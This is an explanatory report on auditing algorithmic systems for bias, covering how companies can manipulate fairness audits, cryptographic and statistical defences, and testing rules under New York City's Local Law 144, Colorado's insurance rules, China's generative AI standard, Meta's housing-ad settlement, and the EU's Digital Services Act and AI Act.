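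Comparing a company's answers with known outcomes can reveal manipulation when those outcomes differ between groups, because a company that evens out its answers then has to depart from the outcomes. If the outcomes are already equal, fair-looking answers can match them perfectly, and the method cannot detect manipulation.

The reference data must also stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a company knows what the auditor expects, it can always find answers that look both fair and plausible.

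In simulated audits of models that predicted whether people in Minnesota had jobs and models that recognised features of celebrities' faces, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the number of queries rose from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell to zero in only one of the four cases shown, detecting whether a person was smiling. An honest company's model makes few errors on that easy task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on disagreements. In hiring and lending, where the right answer is often unknown, the limit would have to be looser and a company could hide more.

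The method also assumes that an honest company's model never exceeds the limit. If a company had removed a bias found in the reference data, its model might exceed the limit and the company might face a false accusation.

### Hiding the questions in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol that keeps the company from learning which of its answers the auditor will use. The two sides first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment, which prevents the company from changing its answers later. The auditor then draws a random sample and reads only those answers, using private information retrieval.

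In simplified form, the auditor sends a list of encrypted numbers, with a 1 in the position of the answer it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The company, which can't read the list, multiplies each stored answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results. The auditor decrypts the total, which is the requested answer.

The company has to answer more cases and run the retrieval software, but its model stays unchanged and secret, and the company reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit. In tests of the software, retrieving an answer took about a millisecond from the smallest database and 3.6 seconds from the largest, which held eight gibibytes.

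A company that wants to pass reliably now has to change answers throughout the candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap may be larger in the auditor's random sample than in the full set. Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets and calculated how many answers a company would have to change to hide half of each model's gap with an 80% chance of passing. For race in the COMPAS data, the number is 39 of 1,389 in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 under the protocol. With 50 check queries, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%. For a dataset of social media posts with a very small gap between language groups, it rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

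These figures may overstate the benefit. The theorem behind them proves that 156 changes would be enough to pass, but fewer might also be enough. About 78 changes would bring the gap in the full COMPAS set down to the tolerance and give the company roughly an even chance of passing. That is 2.8% of the answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the check queries would be no more likely to expose the company than in that audit.

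The protocol doesn't establish that the company answered the candidate cases with the model it uses for customers. The company knows the whole set and could treat those cases better than others. The auditor still needs check queries or a comparison with the public service to detect this.

### Changes after the audit

A company can also answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. If the auditor repeats its questions, the company can keep the model's answers to those questions the same while changing its answers to others.

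The more flexible a model is, the more easily a company can change it after an audit while keeping the audited answers the same. In a simple linear model, every answer depends on the same few weights, so changing the decision for one applicant affects many others. A highly flexible model can change one answer without changing the rest. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model can reproduce any set of answers, no method of choosing queries protects against later changes better than random sampling. In its experiments on three datasets, the possible change in the gap between groups grew with the model's flexibility. On two of the datasets, the most flexible models could move the gap across almost its entire possible range, even though the audit had covered 10% of the cases.

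Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a company with a perfectly flexible model could widen the gap:

possible increase in the gap ≥ (*N* − *B*) ÷ *s*

*N* is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them, *B* is the number of cases the auditor checks, and *s* is the size of the larger group. Suppose a tool accepts 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. Accepting the other 500 men and rejecting the 500 accepted women would widen the gap, so *N* is 1,000. If the auditor checks 400 cases, the company can still open a gap of (1,000 − 400) ÷ 1,000, or 60 percentage points, however well the auditor chooses them.

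This calculation describes a worst case, and the ordinary models that Verma and colleagues tested offered less opportunity to manipulate the audit. The calculation also assumes that the auditor never asks new questions. Auditors can reduce that opportunity by returning unannounced with new questions.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model. The company commits to a fixed set of weights, then runs software that produces a proof the auditor can check. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) describes a system that calculates an upper limit on a model's unfairness from its weights and summary information about the inputs. The calculation doesn't use a specific test set, so the company has no test questions to recognise.

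Proofs give a stronger guarantee than the other defences, because a false statement about the committed model has almost no chance of passing. They also require the most cooperation, since the company has to run the proving software on its own model.

Scale is a serious obstacle. Zhang and Dong report that their system, FairZK, produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 170 times as many. *Certified but Private* (2026), which presents a newer proof system, notes that FairZK gives weaker limits because it uses summary statistics. The earlier system FairProof checks fairness around individual cases, but its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

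A proof about the committed model is also of little use if the company serves customers with a different one. Godinot and colleagues (2026) describe one response, a method by Franzese and colleagues that issues fairness certificates based on the data a system receives in use. Even then, the proof covers only the definition of fairness written into it, which may not be the one that matters in a legal dispute.

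Most of this research assumes that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that colludes with an auditor. Such an auditor could defeat several of these defences by telling the company which queries are checks or by giving it the private reference data.

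## Laws and settlements that prescribe the test

A company has less control over an audit when a law or settlement fixes the metric, the data or the pass mark in advance. New York City's Local Law 144 did this for commercial software, and according to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of such products.

### New York City's bias audits

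The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion in the city. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year and they have posted a summary of the results online. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

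DCWP's rule narrows the law to cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer who gives a software score and a recruiter's rating equal weight is therefore not covered. Software that searches for potential candidates before they apply is also exempt.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, using the categories employers already use when they report to the federal government. The calculation does not cover age or disability. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and rate.

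If a tool sorts applicants into "advance" and "reject", the impact ratio compares the groups' selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and compares the share of each group that scored above it. In a public consultation comment posted on the page for DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the auditing company Holistic AI warned that bimodal distributions, in which scores cluster around two values, could make this metric misleading. In a hypothetical case, a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, giving 40 to half of each group, 90 to the other men and 70 to the other women. The median is 55, so half of each group scores above it and the impact ratio is 1. But an employer who interviews everyone with a score of at least 80 would interview 50 men and no women.

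Small groups can also distort the figures. In a worked example in the rule, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. At 2.4% of the sample, the group is too large to leave out. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to about 0.75 with no change in their own scores.

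### Historical data, test data and the auditor

The rates must normally come from historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. The auditor may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and DCWP lets the auditor interpret that term. The summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. Employers who don't know their applicants' race or sex may not infer it with software, so the auditor must exclude those applicants from the calculations and report how many there were.

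Several employers can pool their historical data for a joint audit, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. Each may rely on the audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide a serious disparity at one employer. If a small employer's tool selects 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 0.5. If a larger employer that selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women joins the audit, the totals become 470 of 1,000 men and 460 of 1,000 women, and both employers can publish a ratio of 0.98.

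The law does not require a perturbation test. DCWP sets no requirements for test data, so an auditor could build it from paired applications, but the published ratio would then mean something different. The warehouse tool described earlier, which ignored names, had an impact ratio of 0.75 on its real applicants but would score 1 on paired applications. A reader who compared the two figures without checking the data source would think one tool was fairer than the other.

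An auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the vendor or employer, or have a financial interest in either. But New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own product.

The published summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. Anyone can recalculate the ratios from the rates, but outsiders can't repeat the audit because they have neither the applicants' records nor the tool.

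The law also sets no pass mark. In the "culture fit" example, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, far below the four-fifths threshold, but New York City states in its guidance that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### How well the law has worked

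*Null Compliance* reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from only 13. Some of the others may have broken the law, but some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so the study calls the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

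Gutierrez, Metaxa and their colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They report extensive difficulty finding the documents, archiving them and extracting the figures. The law prescribes what a summary must contain but provides no central register, so even standard metrics were hard to compare.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025 (Report 2024-N-6). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*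 that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't show how many other companies should have published one but didn't.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants would also struggle to notice a missing audit if they didn't know the employer used a tool.

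DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. However, Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, note that DCWP declined to investigate all the potential violations or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

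City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect municipal employees but leaves the bias audit and its required calculations unchanged. Enforcement may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

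### Colorado's unfinished test for insurers

Colorado planned a more demanding test. A 2021 statute prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through external consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or through models that use it. In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance proposed a testing rule for life insurers. Troutman Pepper Locke (2023) describes the rule as aimed at discrimination by race and ethnicity.

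Life insurers generally don't record an applicant's race, so the draft required them to estimate it. The Colorado Division of Insurance chose Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines a person's names with where they live. For each racial group, the insurer multiplies three figures:

share of people with this surname who belong to the group × share of the group with this first name × share of the group who live in this area

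Dividing each group's result by the total for all groups gives the probability that the applicant belongs to that group. In a simplified example with two groups and invented figures, 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are White. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's area. The results are 0.6 × 2 × 3 = 3.6 for Black and 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4 for White, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 3.6 ÷ 4, or 90%. The method assumes that, within each group, first names, surnames and places of residence are unrelated.

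The insurer would then compare Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with White applicants, using a regression that could control for age, sex, tobacco use, and policy type and size. The insurer would have to test which external data contributed to any statistically significant difference of at least five percentage points in approval rates or at least 5% in the premium per $1,000 of cover. This method still tests past outcomes, but unlike New York's, it allows for some legitimate differences between applicants and attaches a consequence to the result.

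Errors in the estimates of race can hide a gap that exceeds the threshold. If an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of Black applicants, the true gap is six points. But if 15% of the people it assigns to each group actually belong to the other, and the errors are unrelated to approval, the measured rates will be 89.1% and 84.9%. The measured gap is then 4.2 points, and the insurer doesn't have to investigate further. New York avoids this error by barring inferred data, but this leaves out everyone whose group is unknown.

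The insurer would have run the test on its own records. The draft specified the method, so a regulator with the same records could repeat the test, but an outsider without those records could not.

The draft's thresholds have not become binding. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that Colorado extended its governance rule from life insurers to car and health insurers in October 2025. The rule requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in an annual report. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that the state's Division of Insurance has waived this requirement for all three kinds of insurance until it adopts testing rules.

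### China's question banks and pass rates

China sets pass marks. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, for companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public. It lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to infringement of privacy. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health. A national standard developed from this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

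The provider writes its own banks of test questions, subject to these minimums:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

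A model that refused every request would pass the second test in the table but fail the third, so a provider can't pass both refusal tests with a crude filter.

The 90% mark is easier to exploit, because it applies to all the risks together. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each kind of discrimination. If it contains 50 on sex discrimination out of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25, answer everything else acceptably and score 97.5%.

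A model can also pass by luck when it is tested on a sample. A model that answers 89% of a very large bank acceptably has about a one in six chance of scoring at least 90% on a random sample of 1,000. A provider that drew five such samples and reported the best would pass about 60% of the time.

The test also evaluates each answer separately. It can catch a reply that insults women, but not a model that recommends slightly lower salaries to women than to equally qualified men, because no single reply would look discriminatory. The difference would show only when comparing answers to matched requests.

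The provider may test its own service or hire another organisation to test it, and it submits the results when it registers the service with the authorities. A regulator who has the question bank can repeat the test. Two companies' results are not fully comparable, even though the pass mark is the same, because each company writes its own questions and one bank may be much easier than the other.

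### Numerical limits on Meta's housing advertisements

A settlement can prescribe a test for a single company. In June 2022, the US Justice Department accused Meta of violating the Fair Housing Act, partly because race and sex affected which users its algorithms showed a housing advertisement. Meta settled the same day, paying the maximum civil penalty of $115,054 and agreeing to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

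For each advertisement, the system compares the people eligible to see it with the people Meta shows it to. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the impressions (the times the advertisement appears on someone's screen), the variance for sex is 12%. The system then changes how strongly the advertisement competes for space on different users' screens to make the two audiences more alike. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, much as Colorado's draft proposed.

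The parties agreed on the limits in January 2023. By the end of that year, the variance had to be no more than 10% in 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements for sex, and in 81.0% for estimated race or ethnicity. The limits allowed any variance in the remaining advertisements, which were 19% of the total in the case of race. Meta calculated the figures, and the consulting firm Guidehouse checked them as an independent reviewer. A federal court could enforce the agreement, which was due to end in June 2026.

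In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with real advertisements. It reduced variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reached fewer people.

They trace part of the problem to the settlement's metric, which counts impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an advertisement once each to 500 men and five times each to 100 women, each sex receives 500 impressions. The variance is then zero if the eligible audience is evenly split, even though five times as many men have seen the advertisement. The terms also allow Meta to close a gap by showing a housing advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to more people in the other group.

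Outsiders can't recalculate the official figures because only Meta knows who saw each advertisement. But Imana and colleagues ran their experiments with tools available to any advertiser, so other researchers can repeat them.

### Whether to fix the metric

The four regimes differ in how much they fix and who can check the result.

| Regime | What it fixes | Threshold | Who runs the test | Who could repeat it |
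|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Impact ratios by sex, race and their combinations, normally from historical data | None | An independent auditor | Someone with the applicants' records |
| Colorado (draft) | Regressions on approvals and premiums, with race estimated by BIFSG | 5 percentage points for approvals, 5% for premiums | The insurer | A regulator with the insurer's records |
| China | The risks covered and the minimum numbers of questions | 90% acceptable answers, plus two limits on refusals | The provider or an organisation it hires | A regulator with the question bank and the same version of the model |
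| Meta settlement | The variance between eligible and actual audiences | 10%, for a set share of advertisements | Meta, with an independent reviewer | The reviewer, with Meta's data |

A fixed metric prevents a company from trying several definitions of fairness and reporting only the most favourable result, and it avoids disputes over definitions like the one about COMPAS. A common metric also lets a regulator rank companies, follow one company over several years and check a report without first arguing about the method. It costs the company less too, because the company knows before it buys an audit what the auditor will calculate.

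These benefits depend on specifying more than the name of the metric. New York's ratios are hard to compare when one comes from pooled records and another from test data, and China's pass rates are hard to compare when each provider writes its own questions. But each added detail raises the cost and may suit some companies badly. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, the American Council of Life Insurers called Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive" and argued that the required information would not lend itself to useful analysis.

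A company can also avoid the test by no longer using the tool. Some New York employers stopped using automated tools even though nobody was enforcing Local Law 144, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. If the tools were biased, applicants may be better off. But the recruiters who replace the tools may also be biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters.

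The more serious risk is that a company complies with the testing rule while the harm continues. A threshold makes this worse in one respect, because the company gains by moving a result just past the limit and has no further reason to improve. New York sets no threshold, which removes that incentive but also allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.33 and change nothing.

Many of these faults would be easy to fix. New York could require each employer's own figures alongside the pooled ones and have auditors of scoring tools calculate selection rates at the cut-off the employer uses. China could apply its pass mark to each risk separately, and Meta's reviewer could have counted people as well as impressions.

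A regulator could keep the standard metric for comparing companies and add a paired test to find out whether names also change decisions, using profiles and names the company doesn't see in advance. DCWP's rule already allows this because the calculations it requires are only a minimum. But an employer has little reason to pay for a test that the law doesn't require and might produce evidence against the employer.

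## Laws that leave the choice of test to the auditor or company

European Union law mostly specifies what a company must achieve and how good the evidence must be, but lets the auditor or the company choose the test. New York City's rule, by contrast, fixes the calculation but lets employers ignore the result. The audit rules under the Digital Services Act already take the EU approach for the largest online platforms. The AI Act will do the same for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending from December 2027.

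### What counts as good evidence under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. It defines a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks" through which the auditor assesses compliance, including checks of algorithmic systems. A paired test on two user accounts would qualify. The recitals, which explain the regulation but aren't binding, mention tests on the live service, data scraping, attempts to provoke failures and independent checks of the platform's accuracy figures.

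The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence that no misstatement has gone undetected. Misstatements can include errors, intentional or not, in the testing environment that the platform provides. An auditor who uses a special interface therefore has to consider whether it behaves like the public service.

Reasonable assurance has no numerical definition. If an auditor finds no profiling in a representative sample of 300 advertisements shown to minors, the true rate could still be about 1%. On a platform that shows minors a million advertisements a day, that would be 10,000 a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on the materiality threshold, which is the size of error that would affect the auditor's conclusion. The auditor must state this threshold but can do so in words instead of figures.

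Evidence must be relevant, sufficient and, in the auditor's professional judgement, reliable. The auditor chooses the sample without interference from the platform and justifies the sample size and sampling method in the report. The sample should represent the whole audit period, including any changes to the service, and take account of groups such as minors where appropriate. Personalised systems treat users differently, so the European Commission suggests in the recitals that auditors sample from each resulting group, or state the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

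The report must also describe the tests the auditor planned before starting and any later changes to the method, and an annex must include the test documentation and results. This resembles preregistration, except that the auditor doesn't have to file the plan in a public registry first.

### When the auditor can skip the experiment

For every obligation, the auditor has to test the platform's internal controls, meaning the procedures it uses to ensure compliance. To check compliance with the obligation itself, the auditor must at least carry out a "substantive analytical procedure", which means drawing conclusions from information such as logs and design documents. Tests of the algorithm's behaviour are compulsory only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. According to the recitals, audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, but under the binding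 text an auditor who finds the documents convincing can finish without experimenting on the recommendation system.

The platform also influences what the auditor measures. It is not allowed to dictate the method, but the auditor bases the criteria for compliance on benchmarks that the platform supplies. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor considers that benchmark weak, the conclusion is "positive with comments", which still means the platform complied.

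### What the first auditors did

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audit reports, published in late 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It covers three sets of obligations that depend on how algorithms behave. Platforms must let users change how the system recommends content, and must offer an option that does not use profiling. They may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They also may not target advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions.

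The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The table shows what each firm reported.

| Platform | Control over recommendations | Advertising to minors | Use of sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Said it had validated the sorting of minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Found that advertisers could not select sensitive categories |
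| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Accepted the age that users stated | Noted that contracts made another party responsible for the data in a campaign |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes made during the audit period | Left the platform's ability to determine age unexamined, citing European Commission proceedings | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

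Only the YouTube auditors reported comparing recommendations before and after a change to the settings, and they didn't say how large the effect was. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram checked that a button exists, which doesn't show whether pressing it changes the feed. Similarly, a keyword filter can work perfectly while advertisers still reach people with a particular illness through their browsing habits. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services have different users.

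The platforms whose auditors expressed confidence received positive conclusions, while TikTok received negative ones where KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence. Solarova and colleagues suggest that the verdicts may reflect the auditors' methods more than the platforms' conduct. This is a reasonable suspicion, but four platforms and two firms are too few to establish a pattern. Under the regulation, a negative conclusion requires reasonable assurance that the platform broke the rule. An auditor who can't reach any conclusion must instead explain why.

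Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports. Outsiders can't check the audit without the missing figures, but the omission doesn't prove that the audit was poor, because EY may have described its validation of YouTube's age sorting in a confidential annex. The study also covers only the first year, and later audits may have been more thorough.

The auditors worked to ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work other than financial audits. Its usual techniques are to inspect documents, watch a procedure, question staff, get confirmation from third parties and repeat a control to see whether it works. These techniques suit a stable approval process but are less suited to a recommendation system that keeps learning from its users. The platform's own account of the system may also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok told users it had recommended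 a video because they had commented on similar ones. It gave this reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

### An experiment the auditors could have run

Solarova and colleagues propose adding experiments with simulated users. To check the ban on profiled advertising to minors, they would create accounts for two groups of simulated users with the same interests, one aged 14 to 17 and the other aged 18 to 25. Each account would use the platform for up to an hour a day over a period of, for example, 20 days. The auditor would then count the advertisements that matched each account's interests. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

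Under that decision rule, a platform that obeys the law could fail, because a test with few accounts may not find a significant difference. A platform could also pass while showing minors half as many profiled advertisements as adults, although the law allows none for minors.

A better design would vary the viewing history instead of the age. The auditor would register pairs of accounts as 15-year-olds, give each account in a pair a different history, and then have both watch the same videos. If the advertisements reflected those histories, and differed more within pairs than between accounts with the same history, the auditor would have direct evidence of profiling. The same experiment would work on any platform that shows advertisements to minors. However, simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, and the attempt to repeat earlier TikTok audits showed how quickly such experiments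 can stop working when a platform changes.

### Testing duties in the AI Act

The AI Act puts the main testing duty on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices.

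Systems already on the market when these duties take effect may be exempt for longer. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.) Vendors often update products built on language models, so how long those products stay exempt will depend on which updates count as significant.

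Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. For example, a provider might decide that changing the name on an application must alter the acceptance rate by less than one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

The Act gives no figures and doesn't prescribe a paired test. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini's race gap would meet a one-point threshold but not a half-point one. Two vendors could therefore build the same hiring tool on that model, choose different thresholds in advance and reach opposite verdicts.

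*Annex IV* of the Act requires the provider to describe its test data, procedures and metrics in the technical documentation, including the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts. The provider must explain why its performance metrics are appropriate and report accuracy for the groups on which it intends the system to be used. It must also include the test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible, so a provider that ran five tests and filed only the best one would be breaking the rule.

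The documentation goes to authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that governments approve to assess products. The Act doesn't require the provider to publish it. Of the stand-alone systems, only biometric ones such as facial recognition may currently need an outside assessment. The provider of a hiring or lending tool chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result itself, though an authority can later disagree.

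### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A company needs data on people's ethnicity to calculate an impact ratio by ethnicity, and EU data protection law treats that data as especially sensitive. The amended Act lets companies process it to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A paired test on fictitious applications uses no real person's ethnicity, so a company may have to try that first. The company could still argue that a paired test does not measure selection rates among real applicants.

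The safeguards make the results harder to check. The company must not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. If an outside expert later questions the impact ratio, nobody may be able to recalculate it. The company can reduce this problem by keeping the code and the counts it produced for each group, provided the counts are large enough not to identify anyone.

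### What authorities can demand

*Article 74* gives national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data where they need it for their work. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after behavioural tests and document checks have failed to settle the question.

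The EU's general product-safety rules also let authorities buy samples under a cover identity. For an AI product, this could mean opening an ordinary customer account and sending a paired test through it. The company would then find it harder to recognise the test and prepare special answers.

Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for a company's documentation. If the documentation isn't enough to show whether the company broke the law, they can request a technical test under Article 77. The authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the body that asked for it. Not every national authority will have the staff to run such a test, but Article 84 requires the Commission to designate testing centres to support them.

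The Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI within the largest platforms. It can order a company to provide access to a system and to keep "data and documents". The Act doesn't say whether such an order requires the company to keep an old model running, which an expert would need to repeat a test.

For AI within those platforms, the starting point is the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. Under an unusual restriction in the recitals to the 2026 amendments, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office might therefore be unable to use a damaging result from a platform audit in an AI Act case, and would then have to run the test again.

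### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the 2026 amendments left the two main provisions on evaluation unchanged. Under Article 55, developers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer has not provided enough information or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or access to the source code.

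These rules already apply, but they contain little about discrimination in hiring. The code of practice that most developers use to show compliance focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. A developer could meet its duties on all four without running any paired tests on job applications. That testing falls to the company that turns the model into a hiring tool.

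### What a harmonised standard would change

European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the Act's general requirements. A standard becomes "harmonised" when they write it at the Commission's request and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may use other methods, but they have to describe them in detail and can't rely on the presumption. The codes of practice for general-purpose models don't create a presumption of conformity either.

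The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still some way from that point. On July 10, 2026, Danish Standards reported in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that the draft had gone to the Commission and should enter public consultation in September. The drafters must then address the comments, national members must vote, and the Commission must decide whether to cite the standard. Only the standard on quality management had passed its final vote by July.

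Standards work on robustness is further behind, or at least less visible. The drafters planned to cover robustness and accuracy in the second part of the standard prEN 18229. Danish Standards listed the first part, on logging, as open for consultation but gave no status for the second.

A bias standard could make test results easier to compare, but only if it specifies the calculations. If it only requires companies to choose a suitable metric and justify it, two companies could both follow the standard and still produce figures that cannot be compared.

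### Two American approaches

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can regulate AI testing through advertising law, which requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before it makes the claim. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of advertising, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The settlement bars the company from making such claims unless "competent and reliable testing" supports them. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate.

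The FTC also looks at whether the test matches the claim. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had built the underlying model for academic writing, and the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text. A vendor that tests a hiring tool on office jobs and advertises it as unbiased for every job would face the same objection.

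This standard is flexible because the claim determines the test, but a company can avoid it by making no claim. For example, a vendor that never mentions bias in its advertising has nothing to substantiate, however badly its tool treats applicants.

Colorado has moved away from requiring companies to assess their AI systems. Its 2024 AI law would have made companies that use high-risk AI carry out impact assessments, including an analysis of discrimination risks. On May 14, 2026, before those duties took effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but when the firm was writing, a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still have delayed it.

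Under the new law, a company must tell people when it uses an automated system that materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them. If the decision goes against a person, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then correct false information and ask for a review by someone with the authority to change the decision. Developers must tell their customers about a system's known limitations and risks, and both developers and customers must keep compliance records for three years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules.

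People learn from these notices that a company used a system, but an explanation of one rejection can't show that the system rejects one group more often. Companies can comply without ever comparing outcomes between groups, so the three years of records that a person who suspects discrimination could request in a lawsuit may not include any test.

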